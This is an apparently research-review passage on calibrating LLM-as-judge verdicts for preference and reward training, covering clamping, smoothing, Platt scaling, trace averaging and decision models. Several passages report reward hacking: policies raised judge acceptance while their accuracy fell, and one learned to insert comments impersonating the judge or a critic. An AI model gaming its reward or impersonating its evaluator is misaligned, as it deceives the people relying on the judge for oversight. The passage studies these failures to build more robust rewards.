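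The reward in these experiments was the average of eight verdicts, yet the policy still exploited the judge. This is consistent with the main problem being bias rather than noise, because averaging verdicts reduces noise but does not remove bias.

### Graded rewards can fail and hard rewards can hold

A policy can still exploit a reward that is spread out. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on grade-school math with direct judges. The reward was a calibrated probability that the answer was correct. In one case, the share of answers that a three-billion-parameter judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Wang had calibrated the probabilities on answers from before training, and by the end the policy was writing quite different answers. Accuracy rose by no more than four percentage points in any of the 12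 combinations of policy and judge.

A hard reward can also resist exploitation if the judge solves the problem itself instead of evaluating the policy's answer. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a Qwen3-4B model on its own judgments of its math answers. When the judge evaluated the answer it was shown, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 89%. When it instead solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted only an exact match, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over the course of training, although the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

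How often the judge accepted wrong answers depended heavily on what its reasoning contained. A judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 72% of the wrong answers from a policy that had learned to exploit it. When Zhou required the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison, that fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer. This works for math because the judge only has to check whether two numbers match. For an open-ended question, such as why the sky is blue, a judge could write its own explanation first, but it would still have to decide whether the policy's explanation was better or worse.

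## Clamping and rescaling the verdict probability

A trainer can leave the judge unchanged and adjust the probability it returns before using that probability as a label or reward. This adds little compute because it needs no extra runs of the judge. But the correction uses only p_z, so it can shrink overconfident labels but cannot identify the undecided pairs.

### The Constitutional AI experiments

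Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave the first clear report of verdict concentration, and a remedy for it, in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. A model wrote two responses to a prompt meant to provoke bad behaviour, and a judge chose the less harmful one according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, fitted a preference model to the combined data, and trained the policy against that model.

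In the version without reasoning, the judge was a pretrained model, and the normalized probabilities of its two options served as soft labels. These gave "much better results" than hard labels. Bai and colleagues suspected this was because the soft labels were already fairly well calibrated. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from the same company, had found that large pretrained models were well calibrated when choosing between lettered options.

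In the version with reasoning, the judge was a model that Anthropic had already trained on human feedback to be helpful, because it wrote better reasoning. In its traces, it usually stated which option it preferred, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated. Policies trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore *clamped* the probabilities, moving any value outside a set range to the nearest limit. A range of 20% to 80% improved the results slightly, and a range of 40% to 60%, which they used for their main results, improved them further.

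The evidence for this is thin. Bai and colleagues present the label comparisons among strategies that "qualitatively" seemed to give more diverse and better responses, and they report no win rates for hard, soft or clamped labels. Crowdworkers compared the final policies, and the one trained with reasoning and clamping seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained without reasoning. But the two policies also had different judges, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clamping. Bai and colleagues also mention that sampling several traces per label would have given soft labels directly, which the next section covers.

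### What the 40–60 clamp does to saturated labels

When verdicts are concentrated, almost every p_z lies outside 0.4–0.6, so clamping changes almost every label to 0.6 or 0.4. This cuts the score gap for a single verdict of 0.999 from 6.9 to 0.41. Narrow and clear wins then get the same label, but this loses little information for a reasoning judge, because both would probably have been near 0.999 without clamping. Clamping a direct judge's probabilities would lose more information, since 0.65 and 0.95 would both become 0.6.

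Some of the difference between narrow and clear wins can return if the preference model averages over many similar pairs. Suppose the judge chooses A with probability p̄ on each of them. The average clamped label is then

0.6·p̄ + 0.4·(1 − p̄) = 0.4 + 0.2·p̄

and the preference model's best gap is the log-odds of that average:

| Share of runs choosing A | Gap without clamping | Average label after clamping | Gap after clamping |
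|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The preferences stay in the same order, but the clearest one in the table now has a gap 5 times that of the narrowest, instead of 17 times. Log-odds are nearly linear near 0.5, so the clamped gap is close to 0.8 × (p̄ − 0.5). It rises steadily with the share of runs that choose A, to a maximum of 0.41. If the preference model memorizes individual pairs instead of averaging, each pair gets a gap of 0.41 in one direction or the other, and a gap of 0.41 in the wrong direction does much less damage than one of 6.9.

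Clamping does less when the verdict probability is itself the reward. In the earlier GRPO group of two wins and two losses, clamping would change the rewards from 0.999 and 0.001 to 0.6 and 0.4, but dividing by the standard deviation would still give advantages of +1 and −1. If the trainer omits the division, clamping shrinks the advantages to about a fifth of their size, which weakens the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Clamping does not show which of the two winners is better in either case.

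### Label smoothing

Label smoothing, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) credits to Szegedy and colleagues in 2016, moves every label part of the way toward an even split. For a pair of answers, with a smoothing rate ε,

new label = (1 − ε)·t + ε·(1 − t)

With ε = 0.4, smoothing changes hard labels to 0.6 and 0.4, as the 40–60 clamp does. The two methods differ only on moderate labels. The clamp leaves a label of 0.55 unchanged, while smoothing moves it to 0.51. The clamp changes both 0.7 and 0.9 to 0.6, while smoothing changes them to 0.54 and 0.58, which keeps them distinct. A reasoning judge produces few moderate labels, so the choice of method makes little difference for its verdicts.

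*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) writes the same adjustment as a weighted sum of two losses, one for the recorded label and one for the opposite label. The rate ε is then an estimate of how often labels are wrong. The paper also develops an alternative that corrects for wrong labels instead of softening all of them. If a quarter of labels are wrong, this method in effect counts a recorded 1 as 1.5 and a recorded 0 as −0.5. Three right labels and one wrong one then average (3 × 1.5 − 0.5)/4 = 1, as if all four had been right. This suits pairs on which every reader would agree but the judge is sometimes wrong. If the judge always chooses A but only three-quarters of readers do, the label should be lowered to 0.75, which smoothing can do but this correction can't.

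A fixed smoothing rate treats all pairs alike. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that smoothing helps against noisy preferences if the trainer can accurately identify the noisy pairs. A reasoning judge's probability is of little use for identifying them because it is near 0 or 1 for almost every pair. The method in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) instead uses the gap between the scores the model in training gives the two answers, and in effect smooths more when the gap is small. This could work with concentrated verdicts because the amount of smoothing depends on that gap rather than on p_z.

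Methods that rely on the label's confidence would fail here. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), a label of 0.95 leaves the training update at almost full size, while a label of 0.55 makes it very small. If every label is 0.999 or 0.001, every update stays at full size.

### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Two standard corrections work on the log-odds, x = log(p_z / (1 − p_z)):

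temperature scaling: new p = σ(x / T)

Platt scaling: new p = σ(a·x + b)

A temperature T above 1 pulls every probability toward 0.5. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a, which stretches or shrinks them, and then shifts them by b. According to *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), the trainer fits T, a and b on labelled examples held out from training, choosing the values that make the correct labels most likely. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) notes that temperature scaling is Platt scaling without the shift.

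The shift matters when a judge errs more in one direction. Suppose its verdicts are all at 0.999 or 0.001, and it is right 80% of the time when it chooses A and 70% when it chooses B. Platt scaling can map the two values to 0.80 and 0.30, with scale a = 0.16 and shift b = 0.27. Temperature scaling has no shift, so it must give both verdicts the same confidence. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared the two methods on combined verdicts from several judges and found a log loss on RewardBench of 0.022 with Platt scaling and 0.229 with temperature scaling (lower is better). The gap was wider on JudgeBench. More flexible curves overfitted when the scores took only a few distinct values, as a reasoning judge's scores tend to do.

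Researchers disagree about whether a temperature can recalibrate very confident models. In a quick experiment in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a model trained on human feedback was badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. The paper warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways a temperature can't fix. Müller and colleagues argue, without testing it, that temperature scaling is ineffective for polarized models because the gaps between options have become so large that differences among the gaps are mostly noise.

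For reasoning judges, a large enough temperature can correct the average verdict probability. A temperature of 2.5 would lower a verdict of 0.999 only to 0.94, but a temperature of 6.3 would lower it to 0.75. However, a temperature of 6.3 also turns a verdict of 0.99 into 0.67 and one of 0.99999 into 0.86. Those two verdicts probably differ mainly in how firmly the trace stated its conclusion. Temperature scaling makes that difference look like a real difference in preference, while clamping at least discards it.

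Neither method changes the order of the scores if T and a are positive. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) illustrates this with models that answered yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Raising the temperature on their saved scores improved Gemma-31B's calibration and changed Qwen2.5-72B's less. Both models ranked true claims above false ones practically as well as before, and every wrong answer stayed wrong.

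Clamping and rescaling also cannot recover the judge's uncertainty across runs. A single run can give p_z = 0.999 whether the judge would choose A in every run or in only 60% of them, and any formula that takes only p_z as its input must return the same value in both cases. This is true of clamping, smoothing, temperature scaling and Platt scaling, however much labelled data is used to fit them.

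### The best single label

If all verdicts look alike, the best a trainer can do is give them all the same well-chosen confidence. Suppose a judge's verdicts are right 75% of the time. If q is the label for the chosen answer, the expected log loss is

−0.75·log q − 0.25·log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.75. The corresponding score gap is log 3, or 1.10. *Learning LLM Preference over Intra-Dialogue Pairs* (2025) proves that calibrated scores like this can replace true labels in training without biasing the updates. Estimating the 75% takes a modest amount of human work, since 300 labelled pairs give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

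The label is right on average but can be wrong for every individual pair. If half the pairs are easy and half are hard, and the judge gets 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones right, its overall accuracy is still 75%. The gap should be 2.94 for the easy pairs and 0.20 for the hard ones, but both get 1.10. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) raises a similar problem for reward models, where the same score can mean different things for a coding question and a creative writing prompt. With enough labels, a trainer can fit a separate correction for each type of prompt, but the corrections go out of date as the policy's answers change, as they did in Wang's math experiments.

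The 40–60 clamp worked better than the 20–80 clamp, even though it looks too severe by this standard. A label of 0.6 is calibrated for a judge that is right 60% of the time. Bai and colleagues report that models could already pick the better response in well over 90% of an earlier set of 221 comparisons, although the researchers then wrote harder ones. If their judge was right on 75% of the training pairs, the 20–80 clamp, with its gap of 1.39, was closer to calibrated than the 40–60 clamp, with its gap of 0.41.

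This suggests that clamping helped mainly by limiting the size of the reward, and only secondarily by calibrating the labels. The paper does not state this, but the inference is consistent with the extreme responses it reports without the clamp. All the reinforcement learning runs also used the same settings, so smaller score gaps would have weakened the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the inference is correct, a stronger penalty with unclamped labels might have worked about as well.

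But the judge may have been much less accurate on the training pairs than on the test questions. Both responses in a pair came from the same model and the same prompt, and Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLCD* that such responses are often too similar to label reliably. If the judge was right on only about 60% of the training pairs, a label of 0.6 was well calibrated.

### Later work on AI preference labels

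Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of clamping since 2022. Anthropic's follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai et al., 2023), avoided the issue by using a pretrained judge without written reasoning and training preference models on the judge's normalized probabilities.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Google researchers Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used a reasoning judge, apparently without clamping its probabilities. They had PaLM 2 explain which response was better, then used its probabilities for "1" and "2" as soft labels. Human evaluators preferred the resulting policy's summaries to those of the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human preferences. So a reasoning judge's labels can train a good policy without clamping, at least on that task. It may have helped that the researchers ran the judge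 with the responses in both orders and averaged the results, so two near-certain verdicts that contradicted each other became a label of about 0.5.

Yang and colleagues had the opposite problem when they reproduced Anthropic's method with a small direct judge, LLaMA-7B. Its soft labels produced a very weak preference model, so they switched to hard labels. In one of their examples, the judge gave the winner a probability of 0.577, and about 60% of its labels were even closer to 0.5. A 30-billion-parameter judge produced more polarized labels. Soft labels therefore aren't always better than hard ones, and shrinking them further can leave too little signal for training.

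*GRAM* (2025) found label smoothing critical for training a reward model that predicts which of two responses people prefer, although it notes that smoothing had generally not helped language models much.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that hard labels worked better than soft ones for training models to check individual steps in math solutions. For each step, the researchers generated eight continuations and used the results to make either a soft or a hard label. The two kinds performed about equally at first, but hard labels did substantially better once the researchers filtered out unreliable data. They argue that a step in a proof or calculation is either correct or not, so a fractional label only adds noise. The same reasoning would favour hard labels when one answer contains a plain factual error, but not when readers are divided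 over two explanations of why the sky is blue.

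## Averaging verdicts over several reasoning traces

Running the judge several times on each pair can identify the pairs on which it is undecided, which clamping and rescaling can't do because they use only a single p_z. The average of p_z over n sampled traces estimates p̄, so averaging recovers the uncertainty that a single near-certain verdict doesn't show. Its main drawback is the number of traces it requires.

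### How many traces it takes

The average of n independent traces has a variance of Var(p_z)/n. When verdicts are concentrated, Var(p_z) is close to p̄(1 − p̄), by the variance identity, so

variance of the average ≈ p̄(1 − p̄) / n

With p̄ = 0.6 and eight traces, the standard error of the average verdict is √(0.24/8), or about 0.17. Distinguishing an answer with p̄ = 0.60 from one with p̄ = 0.55 at two standard errors takes about 780 traces per answer.

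Fewer traces can still improve training. In the earlier GRPO group, where four answers had a p̄ of 0.6 and four had 0.4, the better answers would get an advantage of +1 if the reward were p̄ itself. The table shows how their average advantage approaches +1 as the number of traces grows:

| Traces per answer | Standard error at p̄ = 0.6 | Average advantage of a better answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
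| 4 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

A trainer who wants log-odds should average the probabilities and then convert the average, because averaging the log-odds of single traces keeps the bias described earlier. The result can still be misleading with a small sample. For about 1.7% of pairs with a p̄ of 0.6, all eight traces favour A at 0.999, which gives log-odds of 6.9. Adding one imaginary vote to each side changes the count from 8–0 to 9–1 and lowers the log-odds to 2.2.

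Running the judge several times on each pair matters less when the trainer is labelling data for a preference model. With a budget of 1,000 traces, a trainer could label 1,000 pairs once or 125 pairs eight times. Labelling 1,000 pairs covers more prompts, and if many of the pairs are similar, the preference model averages their labels anyway. Repeated runs are more useful if the preference model tends to memorize individual pairs, or if the judge's scores go straight into GRPO.

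### Five traces in 2022 and eight votes in 2026

Bai and colleagues tried averaging in their Constitutional AI work, but only when testing the judge. On 438 pairs of responses with known preferred answers, written reasoning significantly raised the larger models' accuracy. Averaging the probabilities from five traces gave a "further small boost".

This comparison isolates the effect of averaging, but only on accuracy. Averaging five near-certain verdicts is nearly the same as taking a majority vote. If a judge picks the better response on 60% of its traces, the majority of five picks it 68% of the time. At 95% the majority is right 99.9% of the time, and at 40% only 32% of the time. The overall gain will be small if the judge nearly always repeats its verdict, or if losses on the pairs it usually gets wrong offset gains on the pairs it usually gets right. DeepSeek's gain from voting over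 six judgments is of the same kind.

Bai and colleagues labeled each training pair using one trace and clamped the result. Five traces for each of their 182,831 comparisons would have meant about 914,000 traces. But they did vary the judge's instructions by choosing a principle at random for each pair. They judged qualitatively that this made the preference model notably more robust than using one principle throughout. Each pair still had only one label, so the averaging took place across pairs, in the preference model.

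Kenton and colleagues averaged verdicts during training, using the share of eight votes in a solution's favour as its reward. A solution with six favourable votes received 0.75, and in the debate version the critic received the remaining 0.25. The reward depended only on the votes, not on how close each verdict probability was to 0 or 1.

The researchers say that averaging smooths the reward, but they didn't test how much it helps. Every version with a model as judge averaged eight votes, including the one in which the policy learned to exploit the judge. The only other number they mention is seven, which they used in a preliminary experiment so that two methods would have the same number of judgments. We therefore know that averaging eight votes doesn't prevent reward hacking, but not how training would have gone with a single vote.

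In a side experiment, the researchers trained a critic to convince the judge of the correct verdict, using the true answers to set the reward. The critic improved slowly, and they suggest that the judge may have been too noisy or too hard to sway. More votes would help only if the judge was noisy, because a judge that can't be swayed would just repeat the same verdict.

### Combining the votes

The benefit of several runs also depends on how the trainer combines them. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) had two models score answers from 1 to 5, sampling five scores for each answer. The mean of GPT-4o's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.666, compared with 0.647 for the most common score and 0.635 for a single greedy run. If the judge gives a 4 three times and a 5 twice, the mean is 4.4, while the most common score is 4 and leaves out the two 5s.

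Using the mean helped about as much when GPT-4o scored without written reasoning, raising the correlation from 0.636 to 0.664. So the benefit of averaging isn't specific to reasoning judges.

Ties make verdicts harder to average. In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) studied judges that can answer A, B or "same". They found that the verdict distribution is "sharply peaked" once the trace is written, and that weighting each trace by its own probability added little, so they ignored the probabilities and counted votes.

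Suppose 12 traces give seven votes for A, two for B and three ties. The method first turns the counts into two numbers:

s = ½ log((votes for A + 1) / (votes for B + 1)) = ½ log(8/3) = 0.49

t = log((ties + 1) / (all votes + 1)) = log(4/13) = −1.18

The first measures how far A leads and the second how common ties are. The method then uses a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that the statistician Roger Davidson extended to ties in 1970:

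P(A) = e^u / Z, P(B) = e^(−u) / Z, P(tie) = e^η / Z

where u = β·s, η = η₀ + γ·t, and Z is the sum of the three numerators. The researchers fit β, η₀ and γ to a small set of labelled examples, 5% of each dataset. Finally, the method picks the verdict with the lowest expected error, where confusing a tie with a win counts as 1 and choosing the wrong winner counts as 2.

The result depends heavily on the fitted values. With the average values for Chinese–English translation, the 12 votes above give A a probability of 0.63 and a tie 0.10, but with the average values for the math task, they give a tie 0.97. Even 12 unanimous votes for A would give A a probability of only about 0.59 with the math values. In the math data, half of the pairs consist of two accepted or two rejected answers, which count as ties, but the judge usually picks a winner.

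The researchers compared this method with majority voting on two translation tasks and six tasks from RewardBench 2. These are the average errors with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge (lower is better):

| Task | Calibrated, 4 votes | Calibrated, 12 votes | Majority, 4 votes | Majority, 12 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.591 | 0.588 | 0.671 | 0.648 |
| Chinese–English | 0.506 | 0.497 | 0.549 | 0.527 |
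| Factuality | 0.487 | 0.451 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Focus | 0.332 | 0.287 | 0.394 | 0.403 |
| Math | 0.306 | 0.285 | 0.360 | 0.384 |
| Precise instruction following | 0.451 | 0.414 | 0.498 | 0.552 |
| Safety | 0.319 | 0.285 | 0.373 | 0.402 |
| Ties | 0.094 | 0.081 | 0.155 | 0.158 |

With four votes, calibration cut the error by 0.04 to 0.13. Tripling the votes to 12 cut it by at most another 0.045. Majority voting got worse with more votes on all six RewardBench 2 tasks. One likely reason is that 12 votes split evenly less often than four, and an even split happens to give the right verdict when the two answers are tied.

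Dadkhahi and colleagues also compared the judge with each of eight human raters on Chinese–English translation, using the majority of the other raters as the reference. The calibrated judge beat four of the eight raters with two votes and seven with 12. On most tasks, results changed little beyond 12 votes.

Averaging verdicts helps only if the traces differ. The calibrated method usually did worse at a temperature of 0.1 than at 0.5, because the judge wrote similar traces at the lower temperature and its 12 votes contained less information than 12 independent ones would. Greedy decoding would be the extreme case, with 12 nearly identical traces.

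Dadkhahi and colleagues tested their method only for evaluation and didn't train a preference model or a policy on the results. The fitted probabilities could serve as soft labels, for example by adding half of P(tie) to P(A). But the trainer would need labelled examples from a similar task, because parameters fitted on translation usually transferred poorly to RewardBench 2 and vice versa.

### Training the judge on its average verdict

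Averaging can also be used to train the judge itself. The usual 0/1 reward scores each trace separately. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, instead treat the trace as a hidden variable. A human label records which response won but not the reasoning that should lead to that verdict, so the predicted probability of the label has to be averaged over all the traces the judge might write.

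Their judge evaluates one response at a time. It writes a trace about the response, and the trainer then adds a question such as "Is this response good?" and reads the probability of "Yes". Let Y be that probability averaged over traces, with Y⁺ for the response people preferred and Y⁻ for the other. The predicted probability of the human label is

P = Y⁺ / (Y⁺ + Y⁻)

and training minimizes −log P. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log Y as each response's score.

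The trainer averages the verdict probabilities before taking the logarithm, which avoids the bias that near-certain verdicts cause. Suppose four traces about the preferred response end with "Yes" probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01, and four about the other response end with 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The averages are 0.745 and 0.255, so P is 0.745 and the loss is 0.29. If the trainer instead computed a loss for each of the 16 pairings of traces and averaged those losses, the result would be 0.55, and more than half of it would come from the single pairing in which both traces were wrong.

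The update is proportional to 1 − P, the predicted probability of the wrong preference, which is 0.255 here. A pair that the judge already gets right by a wide margin therefore has little effect. Each trace's share of the update is its "Yes" probability divided by the total for that response. The three traces that ended at 0.99 get about a third each, and the fourth gets almost nothing. The update makes those traces and their "Yes" more likely for the preferred response, and makes the traces that ended in "Yes" less likely for the other response.

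Feng and colleagues sampled four traces per response during training. They compared the method, called BTPO, with a standard Bradley–Terry model that writes no reasoning and with judges trained by GRPO on 0/1 rewards. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs for their two largest base models:

| Base model and training | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
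| Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley–Terry | 67.9% | 58.7% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 0/1 GRPO, pairwise | 64.7% | 52.2% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BTPO | 70.4% | 60.1% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Bradley–Terry | 67.4% | 63.4% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0/1 GRPO, pairwise | 65.3% | 53.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BTPO | 72.2% | 65.2% | 84.2% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives the Qwen BTPO judge 61.4% and 85.4% on the last two tasks, which doesn't change the ranking.)

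BTPO had the highest accuracy in all 12 combinations of four base models and three tasks, and beat the standard Bradley–Terry model by 1.3 to 9.1 points. Its much larger lead over the GRPO judges is harder to interpret. Those judges had no supervised training in the output format, and the researchers counted any accuracy below 50% as 50%. Such low scores typically came from formatting errors, which BTPO avoids because the trainer reads "Yes" at a fixed position. But formatting probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since RM-R1, a published reasoning judge that did have supervised training, scored only 62.7%, 52.2% and 55.0%.

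The experiments don't isolate the effect of averaging either, because Feng and colleagues didn't vary the number of traces. When they removed the factor 1 − P from the update, the accuracy of a Llama-3.2-3B judge fell from 70.5% to 59.1% on helpfulness and harmlessness and from 81.6% to 62.1% on math. Much of the advantage over 0/1 training may therefore come from giving more weight to the pairs the judge gets wrong.

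BTPO also doesn't discourage near-certain verdicts after individual traces. The loss depends only on the averages, so a judge whose traces all end at 0.6 gets the same loss as one whose traces end at either 0.999 or 0.001 and average 0.6. Feng and colleagues tested their judges with a single greedy trace and reported only accuracy. They didn't measure calibration or use the judges to train a policy.

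### Swapping the order and pooling judges

A judge's p̄ is specific to one model, one prompt and one order of the answers. Sampling more traces does not reduce the variation that comes from changing any of these. If p̄ for the short sky answer is 0.70 when it comes first and 0.50 when it comes second, a thousand traces with it first would estimate the 0.70 very precisely but would not reveal the effect of order.

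Splitting the traces between the two orders takes no extra compute. In Dadkhahi and colleagues' English–German task, the error was about 0.58 with 12 votes in either order alone and 0.55 with six votes in each. On Chinese–English, the error fell less, from about 0.53 to 0.527. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares websites, also judges every pair in both orders and averages the accuracy.

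Allowing ties also reduced position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 336 pairs of translations that people had rated equal, with each pair shown in both orders. When it had to pick one, it chose the first translation 385 times and the second 287 times. With a tie option, it chose the first 220 times and the second 199 times.

The choice of judge is another source of variation. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained policies with the same rubric but different judges, and changing the judge affected the results about as much as reinforcement learning did relative to the untrained base model. It also used groups of judges as the reward. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) treats disagreement between judges as a sign of noisy rewards and recommends either combining judges or choosing ones that agree, though judges can also agree on the same mistake.

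*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much this matters. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 in total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

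A pool can also do worse than its best member. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) combined the score distributions of six small judges. With equal weights, the pool's average rank correlation with human scores was 0.304, versus 0.341 for the best single judge on each dataset. Learning different weights for each example raised the pool's correlation to 0.383, but the improvement over the best single judge wasn't statistically significant in the main comparison.

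They combined the judges with a weighted geometric mean and warned that one judge's near-zero probability can drag down the pooled probability of the correct score. With two possible verdicts, this is the same as averaging log-odds, which makes it risky for reasoning judges. If one judge gives A a probability of 0.99999 and another gives it 0.001, equal weights give a pooled probability of 0.91. A plain average gives 0.50, which is more sensible when two judges disagree.

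### Cost, shared mistakes and miscalibrated votes

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that the strongest judges write long critiques and sample them many times, so they use a large share of the compute in each reinforcement learning step. The high-effort judge described earlier wrote an average of 982 tokens per trace. At that length, judging a group of eight answers to a single prompt would take about 63,000 tokens with eight traces per answer, and about 6.1 million with the 780 traces per answer that would separate 0.55 from 0.60.

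Averaging over more traces also can't remove a mistake that most of them share. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments without a critic, the policy learned to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of solutions contained these comments by 30% of the way through training. All eight runs of the judge read the same comments, so averaging couldn't cancel their influence.

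Such shared mistakes may also do more lasting damage than random ones. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or abstain, with judges providing the reward. When a judge wrongly rewarded a single answer, the model memorized it for that question only. But when one judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, the model then abstained on 98% of new questions about such capitals. Averaging over traces can reduce occasional errors like the first, but it would not remove a consistent bias against one type of answer.

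Even a precisely measured vote share may not match what people prefer. On the factuality task, majority voting over Gemini's verdicts produced ties on about 6% of pairs, while the labels had 53%. On Chinese–English translation it produced too many ties, 49% compared with 18% in the labels. Changing only the wording of the prompt moved Gemini's share of tie votes between 12% and 38%. For the sky answers, a p̄ of 0.65 shows how often this judge, with this prompt, favours the short answer, but it may be a poor guide to how many readers would.

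A trainer can use labelled examples to correct vote shares, as Dadkhahi and colleagues did. Their error levelled off after about 60 to 80 examples on the two tasks they show in most detail. This correction uses more information than rescaling a single verdict, because it can assign different probabilities to a 5–3 vote and an 8–0 vote.

Averaging can reveal a judge's uncertainty only if its verdicts vary across traces. If training on 0/1 rewards has taught the judge to reach the same verdict every time, eight traces show no more uncertainty than one, even on pairs that readers disagree about.

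## Reading a probability without written reasoning

A trainer can also read the judge's probability before the judge writes anything, when there are no reasoning traces to average over and no stated conclusion that the verdict could simply repeat. Each reading takes a single pass over the prompt, and repeating it gives practically the same value. In the studies below, skipping the reasoning causes almost no loss of accuracy on some tasks but loses more than half of the correct decisions on another.

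### Next-token probabilities, decision models and probes

Before producing a token, a language model converts the prompt, layer by layer, into vectors of numbers called *activations*. The output layer turns the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next-token probabilities. The trainer of a direct judge then normalizes those probabilities over the allowed verdicts. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one option even without written reasoning, so leaving it out doesn't guarantee a moderate value.

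A *decision model* is a language model fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice questions with a probability for each option. One example is Jev, which the company TypeSafe introduced in September 2026. Some developers replace the output layer with a new "head" that reads the last activations and returns a distribution over named options. Others keep the original output layer and train the whole model on option letters. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su et al., 2026) uses this second method with up to 2.7 million examples. It uses the same cross-entropy loss as preference models, so mixed labels again lead to a moderate probability.

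A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the judge's activations and leaves the judge unchanged. The trainer runs the judge on examples with known labels, records its activations at the position where the verdict would begin, and fits the classifier to them. The simplest probe is a logistic regression, p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the vector of activations and w and b are the fitted weights and constant. A probe needs access to the judge's internals, so trainers can't use one with most judges that companies offer only as a paid service.

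*Calibrated Decision Rewards* compares how well all three predict whether an answer is correct, using versions of one base model, Qwen3.8-27B. The squared error was 0.217 with next-token probabilities, 0.198 with a new classifier on the same model's activations, and 0.179 with a decision model built from it. Always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. The decision model kept its lead when the researchers refitted the classifiers with equal labels, so most of its advantage came from the fine-tuned activations rather than a better output head.

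### A decision model as the reward in math training

The main experiment in the paper, from November 2026, used the decision model to train a policy, Qwen3-1.7B, which wrote eight answers to each math problem. For every answer, the decision model received the question "Is the assistant's final answer to this math problem correct?" with the options "correct" and "incorrect". The researchers asked it in both option orders, averaged the results and applied Platt scaling. They had fitted the two scaling parameters on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and didn't change them during training.

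They ran GRPO for 100 steps without dividing by the standard deviation, and changed only the reward between runs:

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random 0 or 1 | 72.8% |
| Next-token probabilities, same base model | 75.5% |
| Decision model | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random reward is a needed control because Qwen models can improve on math even when the reward carries no information. It added 0.65 points, which is within the noise, while the decision model added 4.65. The policies trained on the decision model and on the answer key both began to write longer solutions, about 1,050 tokens instead of 837. This similarity suggests that the decision model's policy improved through real learning rather than by exploiting the judge.

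The researchers checked the rewards against the correct answers throughout training, across 25,600 answers per run. The decision model's expected calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the next-token probabilities, which had received the same averaging and Platt scaling. Both rewards were too low on average. The decision model also ranked answers better. In groups with only one correct answer, it ranked that answer first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the next-token probabilities.

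It is unclear how much these better probabilities helped the policy. The 1.3-point lead over next-token probabilities has a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1. In 57% of the groups, the eight answers were all correct or all incorrect, so a better ranking could not help there.

The calibration failed on hard problems. The researchers trained another policy on 1,758 problems that the starting model solved in at most three of eight attempts. This time the reward included partial credit:

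reward = r + (1 − r) × 0.5 × progress

where r is the probability that the answer is correct and "progress" is the expected share of steps before the first error. An answer with r = 0.2 and progress of 0.6 gets 0.44. The probability r averaged 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were correct. After 50 steps, the policy reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% with the answer key, a gap too small to be conclusive. Adding the decision model's partial credit to the answer key gave 75.7%.

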